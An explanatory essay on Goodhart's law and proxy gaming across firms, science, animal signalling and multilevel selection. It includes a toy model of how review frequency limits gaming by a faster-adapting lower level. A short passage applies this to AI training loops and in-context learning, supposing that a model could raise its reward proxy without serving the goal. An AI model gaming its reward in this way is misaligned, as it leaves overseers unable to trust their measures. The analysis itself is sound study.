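# When the lower level adapts faster than the level that selects it: why gaming escapes correction

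## Two levels that adapt at different speeds

A salesperson can change how she works every day, but her manager judges her work only once a year. The company wants profitable sales, but the manager cannot easily tell how much profit each employee brings in, so her annual bonus depends on how many telephone calls she makes. Within a few weeks she notices that a short call counts as much as a long one, and she starts ending calls early. Her count rises, but she loses some customers who would have bought after another ten minutes. No one reviews the figures until months later, and by then the higher call count looks like good performance.

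*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) uses short sales calls like these as an example in a survey of similar failures in brains, businesses and animal signalling. The same terms describe all of them. The *goal* is what the company is trying to achieve, here profitable sales. The *proxy* is the measure that stands in for the goal and determines reward or selection, here the number of calls. *Gaming* means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, intentionally or not. The *higher level* is the process that selects, rewards or retrains, here the manager and the annual review. The *lower level* is what the higher level acts on and can itself adapt, here the salesperson. The same person can be at both levels, since the manager who judges the salesperson is in turn judged by directors.

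### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that any regular pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The shorter, better-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The social scientist Donald Campbell said much the same of social statistics, adding that the more heavily decisions rest on an indicator, the more people will corrupt it.

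Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways in which this happens, and only one of them needs an opponent. The simplest, which they call regressional, is statistical. Suppose the proxy equals the goal plus a random error. Picking the highest scorers then selects for large errors as well as good work. If merit and error both follow bell curves of the same width, a person who scores four points above average has, on average, two points of real merit and two points of luck. Every inexact measure has this effect. An extremal effect arises when pressure pushes the proxy to values at which its old relation to the goal no longer holds. In a causal effect, the higher level's own intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher drills general test-taking skills and two test scores that used to be correlated no longer are. In an adversarial effect, a lower level with its own aims acts on the proxy, as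 with the salesperson's short calls.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the gap between proxy and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. They assumed that the size of the gap is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and found that doing so doesn't change the kind of effect when extreme values of both the gap and the goal are rare. They also give an example of over-optimisation when large gaps are common but extreme values of the goal are rare. Overseers have more reason to worry about a fast lower level than a slow one, because the more tactics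 it tries, the more likely it is to find one of the rare ones that raise the proxy enormously and hurt the goal.

### Why the higher level uses a proxy at all

John and colleagues argue that rewarding the goal itself, though simpler, is very often impossible, and their main historical example illustrates why. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid residents for each rat they killed, and later one cent for each tail. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. The officials wanted fewer rats but could not observe that directly. They could not keep a running count of the city's rats, and even a perfect count would not have shown which resident deserved credit for a decline.

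They also could not foresee everything that residents might do for the money. A proxy that never failed would require a model of every possible action and all its consequences. The higher level also has to choose between options. To choose consistently, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C, it must in effect rank them on a single scale, however many measurements go into the score. John and colleagues acknowledge that some goals, especially social ones, are hard to rank this way. They argue that the higher level needs a single score to the extent that it is meant to decide consistently, as a bonus committee or a training algorithm usually is.

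Many firms do pay fixed wages, and economists commonly explain this by the risk of gaming, arguing that the worse a measure is, the less pay should depend on it. But a fixed wage doesn't get rid of the proxy. The economist Edward Lazear pointed out in *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996) that a firm that pays by the hour normally also sets a minimum standard of output and dismisses people who keep falling below it, so it still uses the measure to decide who stays.

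A proxy doesn't always go wrong. According to John and colleagues, pressure towards gaming arises only if the proxy has real consequences attached and there are ways to raise it that bypass the goal. Where the proxy has a tight causal link to the goal, the pressure may have no effect.

### Reward and selection

*Reward* changes what an individual does, while *selection* changes which individuals remain. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric once paid its typists per keystroke, and some of them apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key over and over. This is gaming under reward because the pay changed how existing typists behaved.

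Most real schemes both motivate people and change who works there. Lazear separated the two effects in a case where the measure worked well. In 1994 and 1995 Safelite Glass, an American company that fits car windscreens, moved its workers from hourly wages to pay per piece, with a guarantee at about the old wage. Output rose by around 36 per cent. More than half of the gain came from the average worker producing more in response to the incentive. Some of the rest came from the most productive workers leaving less often and from the firm's new ability to hire people like them. The later journal version, Lazear (2000), reports a 44 per cent rise in output per worker and an increase in profits. People who set incentives at the higher level may therefore also change who works for them, even if they intend only to motivate.

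Motivating effort can also require a much stronger incentive than influencing who takes the job. In *Output-Based Pay* (2003), Lazear considered a manager who receives a fixed sum *a* plus a share *b* of the profit. In the textbook case, *b* must equal 1 for the manager to work as hard as an owner would. But a manager who privately knows that a venture will lose money will turn the job down for any *b* above zero, even one too small to change anyone's effort, provided *a* matches what the manager could earn elsewhere.

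Under either process, gaming can arise without anyone intending it. A salesperson may cut calls short on a tiring afternoon, see her call count rise, and slide into the habit without deciding to cheat. Under selection, gaming can spread even if no individual changes their habits. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated a community of laboratories in which nobody cheats or responds to incentives. Laboratories that publish more have their methods copied more often, and their students start more new laboratories. Careless methods yield more publishable results, so they spread, and the share of false discoveries rises. Adding replication studies slowed the decline in research quality but did not stop it.

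Smaldino and McElreath also looked for evidence of this in real research. They gathered 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, covering social and behavioural science papers from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24 and showed no upward trend, although methodologists had been calling for higher power since 1962. Smaldino and McElreath call this evidence persuasive but not conclusive, which seems right, because power would also have stayed low if researchers were knowingly cutting corners to get ahead.

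### What "slow" can mean

People who complain that oversight is too slow may mean any of several problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The plainest is a long gap between corrections. The salesperson's manager looks once a year and could look once a month.

Reviewing more often does not help when the consequences are slow to appear. A banker who makes bad loans may have excellent figures for years, so even monthly reviews would miss the problem. Deferring bonuses is one attempt to deal with this. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* gives the old British maximum deferral for higher-paid senior managers as seven years, plus a retention period of six to twelve months. In October 2025, the regulators cut the deferral for senior bankers to four years, as Lewis (2025) reported in *FCA and PRA halve banker bonus deferral periods*.

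Delay can also cause selection to reject good candidates. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, simulated firms that improve by trial and error while a selection process removes the poor performers partway through. A firm's current results were often a bad guide to where it would end up, so the process removed some firms that would have done well. It made more of these mistakes when the firms' way of searching produced more erratic results along the way.

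Selection can also be weak. The review may come on time and measure the right thing, but the result may have few consequences. Levinthal and Posen cite earlier research on organisational slack, the spare resources that keep inefficient firms alive. Large or well-connected firms can also survive for years despite performing poorly.

Selection is noisy when much depends on a result that luck largely determines. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that further rounds of such selection can reduce the share of skilled firms. It simulates 50 firms, each with an even chance of being skilled or unskilled. A firm's performance is its skill plus a luck term, and in every period newcomers replace the worst-performing tenth. When each firm draws its luck once, for life, from a bell curve, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. When the luck comes from a distribution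 with many extreme values, the share rises for a while and then falls back towards one half, because only firms with enormous scores survive that many rounds, and those scores are mostly luck. If firms draw new luck in each period, the share rises under both distributions. Extra reviews therefore help a manager when each one brings new evidence, but can make matters worse when they all reflect the same piece of luck.

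Weak selection is even less effective when it is also noisy. A LessWrong post on the *drift-diffusion threshold* explains that in biology, selection cannot pick out a fitness advantage much smaller than the random variation in numbers of descendants. In a larger population, this noise averages out, so selection can act on smaller advantages.

### The speed ratio

The gap between corrections is the one kind of slowness that lends itself to a simple number. Let *T* be the *review interval*, the time between two corrections by the higher level, and let *a* be the *discovery time*, the average time the lower level needs to find a new way to game the proxy. The *speed ratio* is

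r = T / a.

If the salesperson is reviewed every 250 working days and finds a new trick every 25 days on average, r is 10, and her manager can expect about ten new tricks between reviews. If a new trick takes her 500 days on average, r is one half, and there are about two reviews per trick. A large r means the lower level adapts much faster than the higher one.

The discovery time is hard to observe because few people record the loopholes they find. Shaw and Lazear do offer some evidence of how much a worker can change within one annual interval. They found that workers at an autoglass company produced 53 per cent more after a year in the job than when they started. That gain came from honest learning, but a person who can learn the work that fast can presumably learn to game the bonus scheme too.

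The ratio also omits delayed consequences, weak selection and noise, and it counts all tricks equally, though one ruinous trick may do more harm than ten petty ones. T is not always fixed from outside, either. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, a 2021 paper, models an online platform that knows how quickly its users adapt and can choose to update its rules more slowly or more quickly than they do.

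Animal learning under natural selection has the same structure as the salesperson's case. Natural selection in effect favours reproduction and changes a species over generations, but an individual animal learns within its lifetime from inner rewards, such as the taste of sweetness, that only roughly track what is good for survival. The animal can therefore learn to get the reward without the benefit, as perhaps happens in addiction, long before selection could change the reward.

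The remaining case is artificial intelligence. A *training loop* repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, according to a reward or loss. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed between updates, but the model can still change its behaviour in response to what it reads during a task, which researchers call *in-context learning*.

John and colleagues remark that some of the gaming seen inside companies may exist only because markets have not yet had time to correct it. Can a higher level keep gaming in check when the lower level adapts much faster? One answer is that selection at the higher level eventually limits gaming, because a firm whose internal measures drift too far from profit goes bankrupt. John and colleagues expect this constraint to pass down through every level below, in what they call a *proxy cascade*. A second answer is that correction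 comes too late, because the lower level has found new ways to game the proxy by the time the higher level has dealt with the old ones. A third is that speed matters less than good rules and foresight, so a slow higher level can do well if it works out how the lower level will respond before it commits itself.

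## The view that higher selection keeps gaming in check

The proxy cascade is the most optimistic answer to the problem of gaming. A firm is itself under selection, so when someone inside it sets a bad measure, the damage should eventually hurt the people who allowed it.

### How the cascade works

John and colleagues explain the argument using a firm in which each level judges the one below. The market selects firms by profit. Management wants profit and judges the sales department by its revenue. The sales department wants revenue and judges its staff by the number of calls they make. The proxy at one level becomes the goal at the next level down, so management uses revenue as a proxy for profit, while the head of sales treats it as the goal.

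Suppose the head of sales inflates the revenue figures with an accounting trick. Revenue looks healthy while profit suffers, and if the gap grows large enough the firm goes bankrupt. Managers would lose a great deal in a bankruptcy, so they have a reason to check the figures well before then.

In the case of the short calls, suppose a salesperson makes 20 long calls a day and sells on one in ten, which gives her two sales. If she switches to 40 short calls and sells on one in forty, she doubles her call count and halves her sales. The head of sales answers to management for revenue, sees it fall, and has a reason to investigate the calls. Top management doesn't need to know that anyone counts calls. If the head of sales does nothing, the lost sales reduce profit, and the firm is in the same danger as it was from the accounting trick.

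Bankruptcy therefore limits gaming directly, by removing firms, and indirectly, by giving managers at every level a reason to act sooner. John and colleagues don't expect gaming to disappear. The pressure towards it remains at each level, and they describe the result as noisy.

The cascade is a serious answer to the problem of speed because of this indirect effect. A market may take years to bankrupt a badly run firm, but the head of sales can look at revenue every week. So even a very slow higher level could discipline a salesperson who changes her habits daily, as long as there are faster levels in between and each acts on what the level above it measures.

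In biology, the check on gaming has to rely more on actual losses, because natural selection has no managers who worry about extinction. John and colleagues give the example of birds whose females choose mates by their ornaments. This can push ornaments to extravagant sizes, but a male too weighed down to survive leaves no more offspring. They offer this as an initial idea that needs more theory and evidence.

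### Survival as evidence

Economists have used a similar argument for much longer. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that an economy can select good practices even if nobody understands which practices are good. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be driving later, although none of them planned their route. Similarly, firms that make a profit survive, whatever the reasons for their decisions.

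Later economists often drew the stronger conclusion that a practice common among surviving firms is probably the best available. John and colleagues note, for example, that some economists have reasoned that fixed wages must be efficient because many firms pay them. On this view, a measure that badly misdirected employees would have disappeared along with the firms that used it.

Alchian's own version supports a weaker conclusion. A firm can survive by making some profit, even if it could make much more, and it only has to beat its actual rivals. He points out that the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Luck can also keep a firm going for a long time. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the players are level again. After ten years,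 about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long survival is therefore weak evidence that its bonus scheme works, unless we know how many similar firms started out.

Biologists make a similar argument about signals. If peahens chose mates by a tail that revealed nothing about quality, then peahens who ignored tails should have had fitter offspring, and the preference should have died out. A signal that has lasted must therefore be informative. One proposed reason is that a large tail burdens a weak male more than a strong one, so strong males can grow larger tails. Another is that the signal is physically tied to the quality, which makes it hard to fake. But biologists dispute how widely this argument applies. A preference can sustain itself even if the tail reveals nothing, because a peahen who chooses a male with a small tail will have sons whom other peahens reject.

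### What the argument needs

This works only if gaming harms something that the higher level measures. The short calls do, because they reduce revenue. But suppose the salesperson promises customers features that the product lacks. Revenue rises this year, and the refunds come next year. If management judges the head of sales on this year's revenue, the head of sales gains as much from the false promises as the salesperson does, and may even encourage them instead of stopping them.

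This arrangement is common in academic publishing. Commenting on the article by John and colleagues, the biologist Milind Watve pointed out that researchers and journals both benefit when a journal's impact factor, a measure based on citations to its papers, goes up. John and colleagues agreed and added that funding agencies may also benefit from the appearance of impact. Adding levels of oversight does not add discipline when each level benefits in this way.

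There must also be competitors who game less and do better as a result. If every firm in an industry counts calls, customers have no better firm to switch to, so no firm falls behind its rivals. Even when a less wasteful rival exists, its methods must last and spread, which will not happen if other firms cannot see why it succeeds or cannot copy what it does.

Sometimes the competitor that games less does worse. John and colleagues recount Princeton University's attempt to stop grade inflation on its own. Other universities did not follow, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy. Students' choices about where to study were a form of selection from above, but they favoured inflated grades.

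Newborn marsupials have a similar problem. Some mothers bear more young than they have teats, so the young must race to reach one. In one observation of the Virginia opossum, 18 newborns competed for 13 teats. A newborn that puts its growth into strong forearms can beat a healthier one that develops evenly. Since only relative speed matters, all of them would be better off if they all grew smaller forelimbs, but a newborn that did so alone would be less likely to reach a teat. John and colleagues accept that firms and species can carry on with wasteful contests of this kind if selection at the higher level is weak enough.

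How much slack a firm has depends on its rivals. A firm that earns 100 and spends 80 can waste another 15 on gamed bonuses and still make a profit. It is in danger only if a rival without that waste can undercut its prices. John and colleagues call market selection a hard constraint, and when another commentator questioned the phrase, they replied that a corporation that stays unprofitable for too long will go bankrupt. Bankruptcy does set an outer limit, but the gaming within that limit could be trivial or could take up most of the working day.

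### Time and equilibrium

Selection also needs time to act. Economists and biologists often study systems at *equilibrium*, the state in which nothing changes because every adjustment has already happened. Such studies assume that bad measures have already disappeared or settled at their final level. John and colleagues concede that real firms may not be at equilibrium, since markets may not yet have had time to respond, and suggest that gaming may be better understood as happening away from it. They add that in the dispute over animal signals, a biologist's conclusion often depends on which parts of the system he or she assumes have settled.

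This concession weakens the argument more than it may seem to. If employees invented one trick and then stopped, the market would eventually eliminate it. But suppose they find a new trick every year and the market takes five years to eliminate each one. About five tricks are then in use at any moment, even though none of them lasts. So a defender of the cascade who shows that no trick lasts forever hasn't shown that gaming ever falls. Alchian attached a similar condition to his own prediction when he said that new conditions will change which firms dominate if they last "very long".

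The best defense of the cascade is that managers don't wait for the market to correct gaming. The speed ratio therefore has to be worked out separately for each link in the chain. If short calls reduce revenue within a month and the head of sales checks revenue monthly, correction at that link may be quick enough even though the market is slow. But if the damage appears only in the firm's profits several years later, the faster levels have nothing to react to until then, however often managers review the figures. The opposing view focuses mainly on the arms race that follows when employees respond to each correction with a new trick.

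### A model without a higher selector

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) simulates a competition in which people succeed or fail by a proxy, as scientists do when universities hire by publication record. The model has no higher-level market that could penalize the competition for using a bad proxy.

It has 100 agents. Each has a level of talent, chooses how much effort to make, and follows a practice, meaning a way of working that it learned from someone else. The model represents a practice as a direction. Let γ be the angle between the proxy and the goal, and θ the angle between an agent's practice and the proxy. An agent who makes effort e then produces

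proxy score = e cos θ

contribution to the goal = e cos(γ − θ).

In the main runs γ is 45 degrees, so an agent that works purely for the proxy (θ = 0) still contributes about 0.7 units to the goal per unit of effort. If γ were more than 90 degrees, such work would harm the goal. Agents want to rank above a cutoff on the proxy but prefer to exert less effort. They may also care about the goal for its own sake, and Braganza calls the strength of this concern g.

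The two levels change at different speeds. Every agent can adjust its effort at each step. Each agent below the cutoff then has a 10 per cent chance of removal, so an agent that stays there lasts about ten steps on average. A newcomer replaces each removed agent and copies the practice of a randomly chosen agent above the cutoff, with a small random change. In the main version, agents cannot choose their own practices, so practices change only through slow removal and copying.

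With g set to zero, practices drifted towards the proxy over 100 steps, and faster when competition was harsher. When Braganza gave the agents a moderate concern for the goal and ran the model for 10,000 steps, the drift stopped before practices became purely proxy-oriented. Agents whose work contributed very little to the goal got little satisfaction from it, and on average they made too little effort to stay above the cutoff. Braganza calls the result *lock-in*, meaning that the system is stable even though its members care about the goal and know they are serving it poorly.

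The harshest competition was rarely the best for the goal. In the 100-step runs with no concern for the goal, results were best when about 60 per cent of agents fell below the cutoff. In the long runs with moderate concern for it, the best figure was about 20 per cent. Under tougher competition, many agents reduced their effort because they saw no chance of winning.

Braganza varied the speed of selection by setting the chance of removal anywhere from one in a thousand to certainty. Practices settled at the same average angle regardless, and only the time this took changed. The final angle depended on the quality of the proxy and how much the agents cared about the goal. In another version, agents could choose their practices as well as their effort at every step. They adapted faster but gamed less, settling almost immediately at an angle roughly twice as far from the pure proxy.

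That result depends on the agents' wish to serve the goal. A salesperson may care about her customers, but nothing in the model gives reason to think that a fast learner without such a motive would restrain itself. Selection alone is also no remedy. In the model, selection spread the proxy-oriented practices because it acted on the proxy, and more frequent selection would have spread them sooner.

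### Institutions that cannot fail

Braganza accepts that markets limit gaming inside firms, since a firm with misleading measures wastes resources and may not survive. But nothing selects among whole systems such as academia or the market itself. A university can lose students to another, but there is no second academic system to replace the first if its measures go wrong. The same holds for a country's only examination board and for a company that its government will always rescue.

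If the cascade is right, gaming should be worse in such places. John and colleagues give the example of a Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and a single gigantic nail when they switched to weight. Customers in a market would have refused to buy either. But John and colleagues acknowledge that the story is apocryphal, so it illustrates the prediction without supporting it. Smaldino and McElreath's finding of low statistical power in published research is better evidence, because the problem lasted for decades in a system without a higher selector. However, it offers no comparison with a similar system that had one.

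Correction is also possible without a higher selector. John and colleagues mention the long contest between drug companies and government regulators in the twentieth century, during which medicines became far safer. Companies often found ways round the rules, and no rival regulator was ready to take over if the existing one failed, but people who wanted safer medicines deliberately changed the rules. Institutions that face no threat of bankruptcy may still have other ways to correct themselves.

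### Failure from whose point of view?

Pernu, another commentator, raised the more basic difficulty that a proxy can fail at one level while succeeding at another. Addiction is a failure for the person but a success at the level of the brain's dopamine system, which helps to assign value to actions. Pernu proposed judging such cases at the level of the larger system, which in addiction is the whole person.

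John and colleagues agree that failure is always relative to a chosen goal, but they deny that the larger system's goal is always the one that counts. A company can raise its profits by selling addictive products. Judged by profit, every level of the firm is doing its job, and the market rewards it, but the customers are worse off. The same is true of pollution when the firm that causes it does not pay for the damage. A cascade can at most bring the lower levels into line with whatever the top level selects for, which in a market is profit.

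Pernu's point also makes the cascade harder to test. When a firm survives for years with a bonus scheme that looks absurd, a defender can reply that the scheme must serve profit in some way outsiders have missed. Perhaps the short calls are profitable because they save time on people who would never have bought. That may be true in a particular case, but if the reply is always available, no evidence could count against the theory. A fair test would name the goal in advance, measure the harm gaming does to it, and check whether that harm shrinks as competition between firms increases.

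## The view that correction comes too late

Even if the cascade works as well as its defenders hope, and someone higher up eventually notices and stops every trick, gaming can still go on almost all the time. Suppose a salesperson finds at the end of January that short calls pay as well as long ones, and she benefits until her review in December. Her manager then changes the bonus to count only calls longer than five minutes. By the end of the next January, she has learned to put customers on hold until the five minutes are up. If this continues for ten years, the manager will have stopped ten tricks, each within a year, but only about ten months will have been free of gaming.

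The manager in this story catches every trick, but the salesperson takes one month to find a trick and then uses it for eleven more. On this view, discipline depends on the speed ratio r, not on whether correction ever comes.

### How often a manager would have to look

A toy model puts numbers on the argument. It is only an illustration and rests on no data. The salesperson searches for a trick and finds one after a random time that averages *a* days. Her search has no memory, so if she has found nothing after a week, her chances for the next day are the same as they were on the first (statisticians call this an exponential waiting time). Once she has a trick, she uses it and stops searching. Her manager reviews her work every T days, and each review has a probability q of closing the trick she is using. She then starts searching again. The share of time free of gaming is

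1 / [ r/(1 − e^(−r)) + r(1 − q)/q ], where r = T/a.

Her career is a series of cycles, each beginning when a review closes a trick. She spends an average of *a* days per cycle searching, and these are the only clean days. The formula measures time in units of *a*, so the clean part has length 1 and the expression in square brackets is the length of the whole cycle.

The term r/(1 − e^(−r)) is the average time from the start of her search to the first review that could catch her. The chance that she finds no trick between two reviews is e^(−r), so the chance that she finds one is 1 − e^(−r). She therefore needs 1/(1 − e^(−r)) intervals on average, each r units long. The term r(1 − q)/q is the average extra time she gains from reviews that miss the trick. If q is 0.5, a trick survives one review on average, which adds one interval.

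Take a discovery time of 10 days, a weekly review and q = 0.5. Then r is 0.7, the first term is about 1.39 and the second is 0.7. The cycle is therefore about 2.09 units, or 21 days, of which she spends 10 searching. Gaming is present about 52 per cent of the time. Other review intervals give these figures:

| Review interval | r | Gaming present if reviews catch half of tricks | Gaming present if reviews catch every trick |
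|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 36.5 | 99% | 97% |
| 30 days | 3 | 84% | 68% |
| One week | 0.7 | 52% | 28% |
| One day | 0.1 | 13% | 5% |

Better detection barely helps a manager who looks once a year. When r is large, the clean share is close to q/r, so doubling the accuracy of the reviews only doubles a very small share. Reviewing every six months instead of every year has the same small effect. Both changes help much more once r is near 1. But even with perfect reviews, clean days outnumber the rest only if the interval is shorter than about 1.6 discovery times. A salesperson who finds tricks faster can also undo a manager's progress. If she needs one day to find a trick instead of ten, weekly reviews that catch half of tricks leave gaming present 93 per cent of the time.

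The most serious omission from both the model and the speed ratio is how much harm a trick does. A trick that costs the firm £10 a day when in use, and is in use 99 per cent of the time, costs about £10 a day on average. One that costs £1,000 a day when in use still costs about £50 a day on average if daily reviews keep it down to 5 per cent of the time. The model also leaves out the cost of the reviews, and daily inspection could cost more than the gaming it prevents.

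Assuming that she uses one trick at a time makes slow review look more effective than it is. Suppose instead that she keeps searching while her old tricks still work, and finds a new one every 10 days. If yearly reviews catch half of the tricks in use, each trick lasts about a year and a half on average, so she has about 55 in use at once. With weekly reviews that catch the same share, she has about one on average.

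The model's assumption that tricks never run out is also unfair to the manager. If only five exist and no closed trick ever works again, yearly reviews that catch a trick half the time will close all five in about ten years. A defender of slow correction can reasonably hope for this where the proxy is simple and there are few ways to game it, but less so where the lower level can keep inventing new ones.

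### Why biologists expected the lower level to win

Biologists met the same problem when they asked whether natural selection can favour traits that help a group but harm the individuals that have them. In his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, George Williams attacked the then-common assumption that animals behave for the good of their species. Wilson (2024), in *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, uses the name Williams's rule for the book's theoretical claim that adaptation at any level requires selection at that level and that selection at lower levels tends to undermine it. Williams also made the empirical claim that selection among groups is almost always weaker than selection within them. According to a peer review of Wilson's article, published by ProSocial World, his reason was that individuals turn over faster than groups do.

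Wilson accepts the rule but argues that Williams was wrong about the weakness of group selection. One of his examples is an experiment by the animal breeder William Muir on laying hens that lived in groups. Muir first bred from the best layer in each group. After five generations, the hens plucked out each other's feathers and killed each other, and egg production had collapsed. The best layer in a group was the biggest bully, who laid more because she stopped the others from laying. Muir's proxy was the number of eggs each hen laid, and bullying raised it without serving the goal. When he instead bred from all the hens in the most productive groups, egg production rose by 160 per cent in five generations.

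The hen experiments are good evidence that selection among groups can work, but they provide little evidence about speed. Muir chose his breeding stock once per generation in both experiments. In the successful one, he let every hen in a winning group breed, so a bully gained little over her group-mates between selections. This largely removed the competition within groups, which a manager with an annual review cannot do.

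Among water striders, insects that hunt on the surface of ponds, neither level of selection overrides the other, and both aggressive and passive males persist. Wilson's former student Omar Eldakar put males and females together in groups with different mixes of aggressive and passive males. Within any one group, the aggressive males mated more often, but groups with mostly passive males produced more young because the females could feed and lay eggs undisturbed. When Eldakar let the insects move between groups, females left those with aggressive males as soon as they could. This checks aggression much faster than the extinction of a whole group would, which suggests that a higher level need not be slow if the victims of gaming can leave.

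The reviewer for ProSocial World objects that Williams's rule may be close to circular, since adaptations for the group would of course come from selection among groups, and that selection at a higher level sometimes outweighs selection below it. The reviewer's main example is sex, which often disadvantages the individual but benefits the species. Williams himself later called it a powerful argument for group selection. If that is right, selection at a slow level has outweighed selection at a fast one in a very important case. The reviewer adds that the level that appears to dominate depends partly on the timescale considered.

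### What slow selection can and cannot do

Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, describes how change tends to be slower at each higher level of the biological hierarchy. A selfish genetic element, a piece of DNA that spreads within a genome whether or not it helps the organism, can become more common every time a cell divides. Cell division is fast compared with the generations of most animals, which are short compared with the time a species takes to split in two. Chance also matters more at higher levels. A group of related species may have only a few members at any time, so one or two accidental extinctions can change its character.

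Some biologists have concluded that selection above the level of the organism hardly matters. Jablonski replies that this follows only if the adaptation of organisms is the only thing worth explaining. Sorting among species is probably too slow to build a wing, but it can determine which winged species persist and how many there are. Among bivalves on the coasts of North America, for example, the size of a species' range in the Pliocene, millions of years ago, helps predict whether the species survived.

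His reply supports the claim that slow selection shapes history, but not that it restrains behavior in the meantime. By analogy, a market that takes ten years to bankrupt a badly run firm may determine which firms exist in 2040 but have almost no influence on how their salespeople make calls this week. Jablonski also reviews possible cases of evolutionary suicide, in which a trait spreads because it helps individuals and then drives the species extinct. Extinction eliminates the trait but doesn't change how the animals behave beforehand.

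Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, asks how often groups must compete for selection among them to count. Imagine animals that share a patch of food. A greedy animal gets more than its neighbours, but a patch full of greedy animals wastes food and sends out fewer offspring. Let x be one animal's competitiveness and y the average in its group, both between 0 and 1. Let s be how often groups compete relative to competition within them. Frank writes the animal's fitness as

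w = (x/y)(1 − y)^s.

The fraction x/y is its advantage over its neighbours, and 1 − y is the success of its group. The frequency s enters as an exponent because fitness multiplies over time. Selection then favours the competitiveness

z* = (1 − c) / (1 − c + cs),

where c is the correlation between members of a group, which is also the share of all variation that lies between groups. (Frank's own letter for it is r, but it has nothing to do with the speed ratio.)

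If half the variation lies between groups and s is 1, z* is 0.5. If groups compete only a hundredth as often, z* rises to 0.99 and restraint almost vanishes. But if 99 per cent of the variation lies between groups, z* falls back to about 0.5 even when groups compete that rarely. Rare competition between groups can therefore be enough to maintain restraint when the members of each group are nearly identical, because an animal gains little from competing with near-copies of itself.

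This protection weakens over time. If a large group goes many generations without competing against other groups, more competitive mutants will probably appear and take over, even if a single type founded the group. Frank gives the example of viruses that evolve within a host. The same thing happens in every group, so the groups become alike and selection among them has less variation to act on. A long interval between rounds of group competition therefore makes corrections rare, and by the time one comes there may be no well-behaved group left to favour. An industry in which every firm has had years to learn the same tricks would be in a similar position.

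Frank also simulated alternating competition within and among groups. In the first cycle of one run, average competitiveness rose by about 20 per cent while individuals competed and fell by about 40 per cent when groups competed. The fall was smaller when group competition was rarer. Selection among groups would seem dominant to someone who measured just after the fall, while selection within groups would seem dominant to someone who measured just before it. In general, Frank thinks that small, local scales often dominate because competition on them is much more frequent, but that larger scales sometimes play an important part.

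### How strong competition between groups has to be

A higher level's effectiveness depends on the strength of its corrections as well as their speed, so rare, severe corrections might do as much as frequent, mild ones. *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Cooney, 2018) combines speed and strength in a single model of groups of cooperators and defectors. Cooperators give up some of their own payoff to help others in their group, and defectors don't. Individuals with higher payoffs reproduce faster, and each newborn replaces a random member of its own group. Groups with higher average payoffs copy themselves faster, and each copy replaces a random group. In a company, cooperators might correspond to employees who serve the goal, defectors to employees who game the proxy, and group copying to one team imitating a more successful one.

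If there are very many groups and each is very large, chance averages out and one equation describes the whole population. Let x be the fraction of cooperators in a group, and let f be the density of groups with that fraction at time t. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, give the general form as

∂f/∂t = −∂/∂x [ x(1 − x)(π_C(x) − π_D(x)) f ] + λ f [ G(x) − Ḡ ].

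Here π_C(x) and π_D(x) are the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector, G(x) is the average payoff in the group, and Ḡ is the average of G over all groups. The part before the plus sign describes competition within groups. Defectors always do better than the cooperators around them, so this part pushes every group towards x = 0. The push is slow when a group is nearly all of one type, because x(1 − x) is then close to zero. The part after the plus sign describes competition between groups, in which those with above-average payoffs multiply and the others dwindle.

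The number λ is the weight of competition between groups. Cooney and Mori (2022), in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, define it as

λ = Λ w_G / w_I,

where Λ is how often groups copy themselves relative to how often individuals reproduce, and w_G and w_I are how strongly payoffs affect success at the group and individual levels. So λ measures relative strength, and speed is one factor in it. If groups compete a hundredth as often, their payoffs must matter a hundred times as much to keep λ the same. A slower higher level means a smaller λ but a larger speed ratio r.

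Cooperation survives in the long run only if λ is greater than

λ* = θ [π_D(1) − π_C(1)] / [G(1) − G(0)].

The top bracket is the advantage of a lone defector in a group of cooperators. The bottom bracket is the advantage of an all-cooperator group over an all-defector group. θ describes how rare nearly all-cooperator groups are at the start. It is 1 if every mix of cooperators and defectors is equally common, and larger if nearly all-cooperator groups are rarer.

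Suppose that cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, and that θ is 1. A lone defector saves the cost of 1. An all-cooperator group averages 2 per member and an all-defector group averages 0, so λ* is 1/2. If groups copy themselves a hundredth as often as individuals reproduce, payoffs must affect groups fifty times as strongly as individuals just to reach this threshold. Above it, the long-run average payoff is

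(λ*/λ) G(0) + (1 − λ*/λ) G(1).

At λ = 1 this gives 1, half of what full cooperation would bring, and at λ = 5 it gives 1.8. In the review model, every extra review reduces gaming a little, whereas here stronger competition between groups doesn't change the final outcome until it passes the threshold.

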